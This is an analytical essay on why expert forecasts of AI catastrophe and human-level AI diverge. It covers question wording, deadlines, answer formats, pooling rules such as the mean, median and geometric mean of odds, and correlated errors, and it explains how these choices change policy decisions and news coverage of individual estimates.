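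The meaning of "catastrophe" varies even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a late-2025 Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered in several rounds and could reconsider after learning how the group answered. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. In LEAP's ninth wave, by contrast, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, even if AI progress is rapid.

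Most of this gap probably comes from the definitions. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that the Delphi study counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy as catastrophic. LEAP's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people. LEAP also asks separately about a "major harm event", meaning at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute reports much higher median probabilities for such an event by 2050, at 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. A $100 billion loss caused by AI would therefore be a major harm event in LEAP but would roughly meet the Delphi study's threshold for catastrophe.

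The XPT's organisers tried to prevent this kind of confusion. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, describes their work in a 2024 podcast, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The organisers found that earlier writers had used "AI risk" for everything from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction. They spent about six months writing definitions, and their definition of an AI-caused existential catastrophe was about three pages long.

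A question about risk needs to state a deadline, even when it defines the event precisely. Karger also describes a later project in which two groups, one concerned about AI risk and one sceptical of it, disagreed strongly about the danger by 2100. Over the next thousand years, however, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics gave 30%. Such outcomes included extinction, or the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in human wellbeing. Asking only about the longer period would have shown near-agreement between two groups that disagree about most of what matters to present policy.

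### Two definitions of human-level AI

In the 2023 ESPAI, the pooled date was 2047 for machines that can do every task (HLMI) and 69 years later, 2116, for machines that can do every occupation (FAOL). These two definitions of human-level AI should produce similar dates, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues also found a gap of more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

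The curves that they fitted to the answers did not create the gap. Adamczewski gives the median answers before any fitting:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much, but they point to two differences in how they asked. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job may well give a later date for the automation of all jobs.

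The instruction about disruption can't explain much of the gap. For it to account for the drop from a 30% chance within 20 years to 2%, respondents would have to think it more than 90% likely that a major disruption would hold AI back during those years. It is more plausible that they pictured something different when they read "occupations" than when they read "tasks", even though the definitions hardly differ.

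A third estimate comes from asking respondents how far their own area of AI had advanced towards human level since they began working in it. Extending that progress at the same rate gives a median of 19 years to human level, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This is some reason to prefer the HLMI date, although progress in one research area differs from automating all work. Adamczewski finds that HLMI has received far more coverage than FAOL, so the public mostly sees the nearer date, though a speaker who wanted to reassure an audience could quote the FAOL date of 2116 just as accurately.

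The answers also depended on whether respondents supplied years or probabilities. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on ESPAI's first round, describes the two formats as logically equivalent, since both ask for points on the same curve, but respondents answered them differently on every forecasting question. In 2023, people who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI at about 2040, compared with about 2057 for people who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 lies between the two.

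Forecasters in the XPT gave similarly varied answers about advanced AI. Hadshar reports that in a post-tournament survey of participants, 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of 13% that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. The organisers defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world just as profoundly. The same number of superforecasters gave a median of 3.8% for "transformative AI" by 2070, which required annual world output to exceed its previous record by more than 15%.

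During the tournament, the superforecasters' median date for an AI system that could pass a set of demanding tests was 2060. Someone asking for their chance of advanced AI by 2070 could therefore hear 4%, 13% or more than 50%. These figures conflict only if they are all presented as forecasts of "advanced AI", since forecasters may reasonably expect AI to pass difficult tests long before it replaces workers, and to replace workers without such explosive growth.

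### Percentages and "1 in X"

The format in which people give an estimate can change it greatly, even when the event and deadline stay the same. The XPT's organisers surveyed several hundred college-educated members of the public through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

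Karger and his colleagues then asked the same people again, this time giving them a list of events with known probabilities, including being killed by lightning (a lifetime chance of about 1 in 300,000). Respondents now had to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, 750,000 times lower than before, and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, 600,000 times lower.

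The organisers changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The examples clearly had some effect, because when the organisers removed the lowest probabilities from the list in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest one that remained. Karger is unsure whether these people were badly mistaken about the risk or only meant that it was very small. If they only meant that, the 1 in 30 million figure reflects the list as much as their beliefs.

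The same doubt applies to the original percentages. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an AI optimist and put the chance that AI causes extinction at about 15%. Many people would consider that alarmingly high.

How people perceive each format may explain part of the 750,000-fold change, though probably only a small part. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that "1 in 20 people" generally seems riskier than "5%", although the two are equal. Respondents who want to express a small risk may therefore pick a lower probability when they answer in the "1 in X" form. A legislator may also react differently to the same estimate depending on how an adviser phrases it. The review recommends giving a statistic in more than one format, and warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different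 values of X.

AI Impacts disputes the suggestion that ESPAI respondents who write "5%" mean something far smaller. It argues that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%. It adds that many respondents gave 10% or more and can hardly all have meant tiny probabilities. Finally, it argues that if careful thought about rare events lowered estimates so drastically, researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI should give lower figures, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones.

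The first of these arguments is weak, because people in the Prolific experiment gave estimates of 5% and 2% before they dropped to 1 in many millions, and rounding doesn't explain the 5%. The argument from researchers who have thought about the subject is better, since it concerns the group whose answers are in dispute. It isn't conclusive, though, because people who take the risk seriously are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

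AI Impacts also points out that researchers had seen the effect only once, and that nobody knows whether the "1 in X" answers are more accurate. In the podcast, Karger tries the method on the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who first guesses that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting is below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raises the guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Rodriguez could reason from one kind of accident to another, but no comparable record exists for extinction.

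When Karger gave the interview, the organisers had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters, so the size of the drop among the public can't be used to correct ESPAI's 5% or the XPT's 3%. The drop is still a reason to put little weight on the difference between, say, 1% and 3% until someone has asked AI researchers in both formats.

### How a forecast of votes became a 23% chance

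Someone compiling estimates can also misreport a question that respondents answered correctly. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's November 2025 announcement of its panel, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any human software engineer, writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. The average expert supposedly gave slow progress a 28% chance.

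The organisers had actually asked what percentage of LEAP's own panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for progress. Each answer is therefore a forecast of vote share, not the probability of the scenario. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, compares this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

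The blogger titotal, whom the post credits with helping to persuade the institute, gave an example. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, the expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it isn't, the expert still expects 20% to do so. The average share, weighted by how likely each case is, is then:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

This expert's belief can lead to three different answers, depending on the scoring rule and how the expert reads the question. LEAP scores answers by the square of the error, so the best answer is 36%. If it scored by the size of the error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. If the expert misread the question as asking for the chance of rapid progress, the answer would be 23%.

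An expert who shares these expectations about the panel and answers 23% must think rapid progress is about 4% likely. Another expert might expect the panel to be reluctant to choose "rapid", with 70% choosing it if progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't. That expert would answer 23% if they thought rapid progress was 31% likely. The published figure could therefore be too high or too low as a probability of rapid progress, and nobody can recover the right probability from the answers.

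A LEAP report author defended the question in the comments below the post, arguing that reasonable people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that asking about the panel's verdict gives the organisers an outcome they can use to score and reward forecasts. The author also argued that a group's judgement is a sensible stand-in for the truth, so the result could still count as the probability that a scenario "best matches" reality.

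This defence works if the experts expect the panel to be nearly unanimous, because the expected share then equals the probability. But the author also said that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, while the post's writer considered it very ambitious. A group that disagrees this much about the present is unlikely to be unanimous about 2030.

The post also objected that respondents had no option below "slow". That scenario includes AI that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that can load a dishwasher. Its writer feared that starting that high would push answers upwards. The report's author replied that "best matching" also covers progress slower than the slow scenario. The software part looks less ambitious now that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a week.

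By 2 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected the report and the announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panellists to choose the rapid scenario. This wording describes the answers accurately, but it can't provide the probability of that scenario, which many readers wanted. In LEAP's eighth wave, the institute asked panellists when they expected a rapid-progress scenario, a question closer to the original claim.

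### Risk estimates that depend on a condition

In LEAP's ninth wave, the organisers asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
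|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the estimate by about twelve for 2030 and by five for 2050 and 2100. The gap may narrow because AI that progressed slowly before 2030 can still advance afterward. Someone who quotes "2%" or "10%" without the condition leaves out the rate of progress that the estimate assumes.

To combine the two parts, a reader needs the chance of rapid progress, which LEAP's announcement had seemed to give. For an expert who holds both median views for 2100 and expects either slow or rapid progress, a 23% chance of rapid progress gives an overall risk of 3.8%. The 4% and 31% chances from the examples about votes give 2.3% and 4.5%. Misreading the question about votes could therefore make the overall risk estimate about two-thirds too high or a seventh too low.

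A condition can also explain apparent disagreement between surveys. ESPAI's 5% assumes that HLMI will exist, and HLMI resembles the AI in LEAP's rapid scenario, for which the median expert gave 10%. The two panels may still agree, because the lower figure is for a more extreme event: ESPAI's respondents were considering outcomes as bad as extinction, while LEAP's were considering the death of a tenth of humanity.

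LEAP's respondents also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on the same scale from any cause. The median expert put it at 15% by 2100 if progress is rapid. The institute then divided each person's estimate of AI risk by their estimate of total risk. The median ratio among experts was about 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

These shares depend on what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. The institute's summary refers to catastrophes "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" ones in others. Suppose two experts agree about every risk, and both think there is a 3% chance of a pandemic that terrorists design with some help from AI. If one includes it in the AI estimate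 and the other leaves it out, their answers will differ by three percentage points.

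## Combining the answers: mean, median and odds

Even if every expert answers the same question on the same day, whoever compiles the answers still needs a rule for combining them. Investors can often ignore this choice. The five example earnings forecasts, which ranged from $1.00 to $1.14, had a mean of $1.04 and a median of $1.02, a difference of 2%. Estimates of AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of a thousand or more, so the choice matters much more. For the invented panel, the three common rules give 15.2%, 5% and 4.0%.

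### Three rules for the invented panel

The arithmetic mean of *n* probabilities is:

mean = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

The mean for the invented panel is (0.1% + 1% + 5% + 20% + 50%) / 5, or 15.2%. The median is C's answer, 5%. A panel with an even number of members has two middle answers, and the median is halfway between them.

For the geometric mean of odds, where *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*), the formulas are:

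pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

The panel's odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1. Their product is 0.00000013, and the fifth root of that is 0.042, which is equivalent to a probability of 4.0%.

Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities instead of the odds gives inconsistent results. The geometric mean of the panel's five probabilities of catastrophe is 3.5%, and the geometric mean of their probabilities of no catastrophe is 82.2%. These add up to 85.7%, but they should add up to 100% because one of the two outcomes must happen. With odds, the two results always add up to 100%.

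Taking the geometric mean of odds is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents this as perhaps the most natural way to understand the rule. Moving from 0.1% to 1% is as big a step on this logarithmic scale as moving from 1% to about 9%, while on the ordinary scale that the mean uses, the second step is about nine times as big.

### What each rule ignores

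The table changes one expert's answer at a time.

| Change to the panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 5% | 4.0% |
| A falls from 0.1% to one in a million | 15.2% | 5% | 1.0% |
| C rises from 5% to 15% | 17.2% | 15% | 5.1% |
| E rises from 50% to 90% | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |

The mean barely reflects differences between small probabilities. A could become a thousand times more confident that no catastrophe will happen without visibly changing it, while E alone supplies 10 of the 15.2 percentage points. The median ignores how far the other answers are from the middle one. The geometric mean of odds uses every answer, but one extremely confident sceptic can lower it substantially.

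The mean is the right rule for someone who thinks one of the experts is correct but has no idea which. If each member of the invented panel has a one-in-five chance of being right, E's 50% alone implies at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, however low the other four estimates are. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a similar case where one expert gives 10%, another gives 1%, and the listener doesn't know whom to trust. The mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If exactly one of the two experts is right, and each is equally likely to be, events like this will happen 5.5% of the time.

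Experts are seldom simply right or wrong, though. They may have seen much the same evidence and judged its strength differently. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out the conditions under which each rule gives exactly the right answer. One condition for the geometric mean of odds is that the experts' reports repeat the same evidence. Suppose two experts both start at 50% and end at 20%. If they read the same study, the combined answer should stay at 20%, which is what the geometric mean gives. If they read two unrelated studies, each study cuts the odds to a quarter, so the combined odds should be a sixteenth, or a probability of 5.9%. Averaging can't give this answer, because any average of 20% and 20% is 20%.

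The geometric mean also has an advantage when new evidence arrives. According to *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), it is the most natural rule that gives the same result whether the experts update before the compiler combines their answers or the compiler updates the combined figure afterwards. If evidence doubles everyone's odds, the invented panel's geometric mean rises from 4.0% to 7.8% either way. The mean becomes 22.3% if the experts update first and 26.4% if the compiler updates the combined figure.

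*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) reviews the philosophical arguments. One objection to the mean is that it can make two events look related when every expert considers them independent. Suppose one expert gives AI catastrophe and nuclear catastrophe a 1% chance each, another gives them 20% each, and both experts think the two are independent. The average chance of each catastrophe is 10.5%, which would imply a 1.1% chance of both if the two were independent. But the average of the experts' answers for both is 2.0%. In earlier work, Pettigrew argues in favor of the mean, saying it is the rule to choose if the aim of belief is accuracy.

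*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that the geometric approach typically does better than the mean in tests on real forecasts, although the mean frequently beats more elaborate methods because those methods fit past data too closely. But such tests are only possible for questions with known outcomes, so they provide little evidence about whether a forecaster who puts extinction at one in a million deserves so much influence on the result.

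The median is the safest choice when a compiler doesn't trust the extreme answers. No single respondent can move it far by exaggerating, and it describes a typical respondent reasonably well when most answers lie near the middle. But when experts divide 100% among several outcomes, the medians may not add up to 100%. Suppose three experts split their answers between slow, moderate and rapid AI progress as 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 10/10/80. The medians are 20%, 20% and 10%, which add up to 50%. Murphy and colleagues therefore report averages for LEAP's questions of this type, and medians for most others.

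A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. The mean of several well-calibrated forecasts can still be poorly calibrated, so some forecasters push the average towards 0% or 100%.

### Answers of exactly zero

If one expert answers 0%, the geometric mean of odds gives a combined estimate of 0% however high the other answers are, unless another expert answers 100%, in which case the result is undefined.

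Answers of exactly 0% or 100% are a common problem in AI surveys. When Adamczewski re-analysed the 2023 ESPAI data, he could not use the geometric mean for the dates of human-level AI because many respondents had given such answers. For nearly every year, many of the fitted curves were also numerically indistinguishable from 0 or 1. In the XPT, seven of 163 people put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero (Grilo 2024, *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

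Grilo suspects that these people meant an astronomically low probability, and leaves their answers out of the averages. This makes the calculation possible, but it removes the most sceptical answers. If A's answer in the invented panel were 0% and the compiler dropped it, the geometric mean would be 9.7%. If the compiler instead replaced the zero with 1%, the result would be 6.3%. Using 0.1% gives 4.0%, and one in a million gives 1.0%. The result would then depend more on the compiler's guess about what A meant than on the other four experts' answers.

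Adamczewski tried limits of this kind on the ESPAI data. When he replaced every probability below 10% with 10%, and every one above 90% with 90%, the geometric mean of odds came out roughly the same as the ordinary mean. Anyone who averages the ESPAI probabilities is therefore in effect treating answers below 10% or above 90% as too extreme to accept. Adamczewski considers these limits too strict, because the survey itself asked respondents for dates at the 10% and 90% levels.

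### From 2047 to 2073

The published 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from the 2023 answers is 2047. Adamczewski's preferred analysis gives 2073, but it combines the HLMI answers with those about full automation of labor (FAOL).

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
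| HLMI and FAOL together, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski changed three things that could affect the dates. One was the curve fitted to each person's answers. A gamma curve can pass through only two of a respondent's three points, and sometimes it misses the third badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers gave 99.98%. He used more flexible curves that pass through all three points. This hardly changed the combined result, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

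The new analysis also took the median of the curves instead of the mean, but this doesn't explain the later date either. When Adamczewski applied his new curves and the median to HLMI and FAOL separately, the 50% dates were very similar to the published ones. The mean and median tend to agree near 50% because the median curve reaches 50% when half of the respondents' curves have, which is also roughly when the mean does. They differ more at the ends. In the early years, a few people who expect AI soon raise the mean above the median, and later a few doubters hold it below. The median therefore gives a narrower range. The gap between a 20% and an 80% chance is 55 years in the new analysis and 79 years in the published one for HLMI, even though the new analysis includes the much more scattered FAOL answers.

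Almost all of the 26-year difference therefore comes from combining the two questions. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI as about FAOL, so Adamczewski adjusted the data to weight the two questions equally. Without this adjustment, the combined date would have been closer to 2047.

Adamczewski has moderate confidence that combining the questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that using the median is. He chose the median for the practical reason that, unlike the mean, it gives the same answer whether a compiler combines the probabilities that people give for one year or the years that they give for one probability. When respondents gave the number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL, the median answer was 70 years, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to about 784,000.

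Adamczewski argues for combining the questions on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) because they are nearly the same, and because separate dates let people quote whichever suits them. One could object that nobody was asked the combined question behind the 2073 date. Adamczewski replies that the published dates already combine two groups whose answers differ systematically, people who gave years and people who gave probabilities. Anyone who refuses to combine different versions of a question should separate these groups too.

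The argument is reasonable, but it applies only if HLMI and FAOL meant the same thing to respondents, and their answers suggest they did not. 2073 is best read as a compromise between two conflicting sets of answers. Adamczewski himself advises against quoting any single year. He recommends giving two points on the curve, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and showing how much respondents disagree. The middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

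### When opinion forms two groups

Adamczewski found a deeper problem in the answers about FAOL. The probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. Many researchers are almost sure that machines will be able to do every job by then, and many others are almost sure that they won't.

No pooling rule can describe a group split between two very different estimates. Suppose 51 people say 2% and 49 say 98%. The mean is 49% and the geometric mean of odds is about 48%, although nobody gave an estimate near either value. The median is 2%, but if two people move from the lower cluster to the higher one, it jumps to 98%. A reader who saw only the two medians would think that opinion had reversed, when 98 of the 100 people had not changed their minds.

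The HLMI answers are also widely spread, but Adamczewski found no such clusters for any year. The 2047 date is therefore a better summary of the HLMI answers than the 2116 date is of the FAOL answers.

### The spread of extinction estimates in the XPT

A single combined estimate can obscure wide disagreement, as Grilo's figures for the XPT show. Grilo converted each forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100 into a yearly risk. Converted back to the whole period, the 5th percentile of the non-zero answers is about one in a million and the 95th is 37%. The non-zero answers ranged from about one in 100 billion to 92%.

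Superforecasters gave most of the lowest estimates, including six of the seven zeros, and half of them put the risk at 0.38% or less. All but two of the 29 AI experts gave answers between about 0.1% and near certainty. The median of all the non-zero answers is 1.0%, but there were three superforecasters for every AI expert, and a more even mix would have produced a higher figure.

The combined estimate depends heavily on the pooling rule. With the zeros left out, the mean yearly risk is 0.120%, the median is 0.0129% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.0055%, so the first is 22 times the last. Grilo points out that this gap is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters, since the 95th percentile is 489,000 times the 5th. But a legislator who receives only the combined figure doesn't see that disagreement, and whoever picked the rule has already decided between 0.120% and 0.0055%.

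The choice of rule also changes AI's apparent share of extinction risk. Dividing the combined AI extinction risk by the combined extinction risk from all causes gives 73% with means, 45% with medians and 40% with geometric means. A speaker could use the same forecasts to claim that AI accounts for nearly three-quarters of extinction risk or for well under half.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

Experts can give different answers because they disagree, and each of them can also be unsure of their own answer. Murphy and colleagues separate the two using a standard result in statistics, the law of total variance. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is, and for a panel forecasting a quantity:

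total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' central forecasts

Suppose two experts forecast the share of work hours in which people will use AI. One expects 10% and the other 30%, each with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 5 percentage points. The total variance is 125, of which 25 comes from the experts' own uncertainty and 100, or 80%, from their disagreement. Two other experts expect 15% and 25%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their average forecast and total variance are the same as the first pair's, but only 20% of the variance comes from disagreement. Better arguments might settle the first pair's dispute, while the second pair mostly needs more information about the future.

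LEAP asked this question about work in 2030, and the median expert's forecast was 18%. Experts gave their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues fitted a distribution to each person's answers, then combined the distributions. Half of the combined distribution lies between 7.3% and 34.6%. Experts' own uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance, and disagreement between experts accounts for 47%. For the share of drug revenue from AI-discovered drugs in 2040, the figures are 48% and 52%. The split is also almost even across LEAP's questions as a whole. These shares depend partly on the shape of the fitted distributions, particularly at the extremes, where three percentiles provide little information.

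Nobody has a comparable split for extinction. The questions in LEAP's calculation concern quantities, such as hours or revenue, for which an expert can give a range. In the XPT, participants gave a single probability of extinction by each date, so a forecaster who has studied the subject for years and one who is guessing can both answer 5%.

Very different panels can therefore have a median of 5%. All five experts could have answered 5% and been confident in their reasoning, or they could have answered 5% while admitting that one good argument might move them to 0.5% or 30%. They could also be the invented panel, whose answers run from 0.1% to 50%. Published shares of respondents above or below a threshold, such as ESPAI's, show disagreement between respondents but not how unsure each one was.

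### How much a large panel adds

A large number of respondents makes a consensus more reliable if the experts make separate mistakes, because high and low errors cancel out. It helps much less if they share the same mistakes, but people often take it as a sign of reliability either way.

Suppose each expert's forecast has an error with variance *σ*², and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *ρ*. A correlation of 0 means that one expert's error is no guide to another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they all make the same error. The variance of the error in the average of *n* forecasts is:

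variance of the average = *ρσ*² + (1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *n*

The second part shrinks as the panel grows, but the first stays the same. Suppose experts forecast when HLMI will arrive, and each is typically wrong by 20 years. The table gives the typical error of their average.

| Number of experts | Separate errors (*ρ* = 0) | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.9 years | 10.6 years | 13.3 years |
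| 100 | 2.0 years | 6.6 years | 11.1 years |
| 1,714 | 0.5 years | 6.3 years | 11.0 years |

The last row uses 1,714 experts, the number who answered ESPAI's HLMI question in 2023. With a correlation of 0.3, going from 100 experts to 1,714 reduces the error by about a month. The larger panel is about as accurate as three or four experts with independent errors.

AI experts can make the same mistakes because they read the same papers, watch the same test scores and know the same few arguments about why advanced AI might be dangerous or harmless. In the XPT, the organisers gave participants the same background material, including earlier expert estimates. Experts can also share gaps in their knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Low estimates from many people who have never heard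 an argument are not independent evidence against it.

Nobody knows *ρ* for forecasts of AI catastrophe, but it is clearly above zero on shorter-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts performed equally well overall on the tournament's short-run questions, and that both groups underestimated AI progress. Averaging the two groups' forecasts could not have removed that shared error.

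Experts who disagree widely can still share an error. A's and E's estimates differ by a factor of 500, but if all five members of the invented panel have overlooked the same piece of evidence that should double their odds, all five estimates are too low.

An ordinary margin of error also doesn't include shared errors, because statisticians calculate it from how much the answers differ from one another. In the example with 1,714 experts and a correlation of 0.3, that method would give a typical error of 0.4 years, when the true figure is 11. The published ESPAI curves have narrow 95% confidence intervals of this kind. Adamczewski notes that these intervals measure only the uncertainty from surveying a limited number of people, and that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

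## How consensus figures affect policy decisions

Legislators may compare a consensus figure with a threshold for action, use it to set a deadline, or treat it as a sign of how much experts agree. The closer the figure is to a threshold, the smaller the error that could reverse the decision.

### A measure that costs 8% of the loss

Suppose a government could remove the whole risk of an AI catastrophe with a measure that costs 8% of what the catastrophe would destroy. If the loss is *L* and the probability is *p*, then without the measure:

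expected loss = *p* × *L*

The measure is worth its cost if *p* is above 8%. A government that uses the invented panel's median of 5% rejects it, and a government that uses the mean of 15.2% accepts it. The defects in the figure can also push it across the threshold:

| Figure the government uses | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five answers | 15.2% | Accept |
| Median of all five | 5% | Reject |
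| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | Reject |
| Mean, with E left out | 6.5% | Reject |
| Median, with A and B left out as stale | 20% | Accept |
| Mean, if the experts answered about extinction only | 3.8% | Reject |

The mean suits a government that thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. If the loss is 100 units, the expected loss is then 15.2 units. The median shows whether most of the experts would accept the measure on their own estimates, but it does not give the expected loss. Here A, B and C would not accept the measure. Following the median is in effect holding a vote, so E's 50% counts for no more than 9% would.

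If the experts are all judging the same evidence, the geometric mean of their odds may be the better average, and the government should then reject the measure. The government therefore needs some idea of why the experts disagree before it chooses a figure.

It also needs to know how well the measure works. If the measure removes only half of the risk, it saves 7.6 units at a cost of 8, and even a government that uses the mean should reject it.

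Sometimes the full set of answers matters more than any average. Suppose the government can wait for research to reveal which expert is right. It would pay for the measure only if D or E turned out to be right, and would accept the small risk otherwise. Its average cost would be (0.1 + 1 + 5 + 8 + 8) / 5, or 4.4 units, compared with 8 for acting at once. The research is therefore worth up to 3.6 units. If all five experts had answered 15.2%, the mean would be the same, but the research would be worth nothing because they agree, and the government should act immediately.

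### Deadlines, reassurance and incentives

A forecast date can mislead a government that is setting a timetable. ESPAI's pooled forecast gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, but also a 20% chance by 2031. If legislators read 2047 as the arrival date and give a regulator until 2040 to prepare, they accept a more than 20% chance that HLMI will arrive before then.

The same policy deadline can look early or late depending on the forecast. A new California law requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). That is eighteen years before ESPAI's date for HLMI, but about two years after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. There is no sign that either forecast influenced the deadline.

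A decision maker may take a median of 5% from thousands of researchers as a precise measurement, although it depends heavily on how the question was worded and how the answers were combined. Another may think 5% means "unlikely" and stop worrying, although a 5% chance of a large enough loss would justify expensive precautions.

When a figure triggers action, people have a reason to influence it. Companies have pressed the forecast database I/B/E/S to drop earnings forecasts that they would struggle to beat. Nobody seems to have shown that anyone has manipulated an AI survey in this way, but a law that took effect when a survey's result passed 8% would create a motive. If the law used the median, experts whose answers were already above it could not raise it by exaggerating. If it used the mean, one expert could decide the outcome. For example, if five experts' honest answers averaged 7.2%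 and one of them believed 10%, that expert could raise the mean to 15.2% by claiming 50%.

### One researcher's "over 10%"

In September 2026, one person's estimate of the probability of human extinction became national news in the United States. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, agreed. Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Hubinger's estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

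Hubinger's estimate was far above the survey figures. In LEAP's ninth wave, a few months earlier, the median expert gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid. Hubinger gave at least twice that probability to a worse event by an earlier date. He may be right, since he works closely with the most advanced systems. But the public heard his number because it was unusual. A colleague who had replied "about 0.5%" would probably have attracted little attention, so news coverage is a strong form of selective inclusion.

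People dropped or changed the estimate's ten-year time frame as they repeated it. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, omits it. Shendruk's (2026) critique of such numbers, *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but then describes the figure as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". Coxon's "end of the decade" and Hubinger's "next decade" are easy to confuse. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, but over four years it is 2.6%.

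Journalists also put Hubinger's estimate beside estimates of different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists about 20% for Elon Musk and 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, and notes that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

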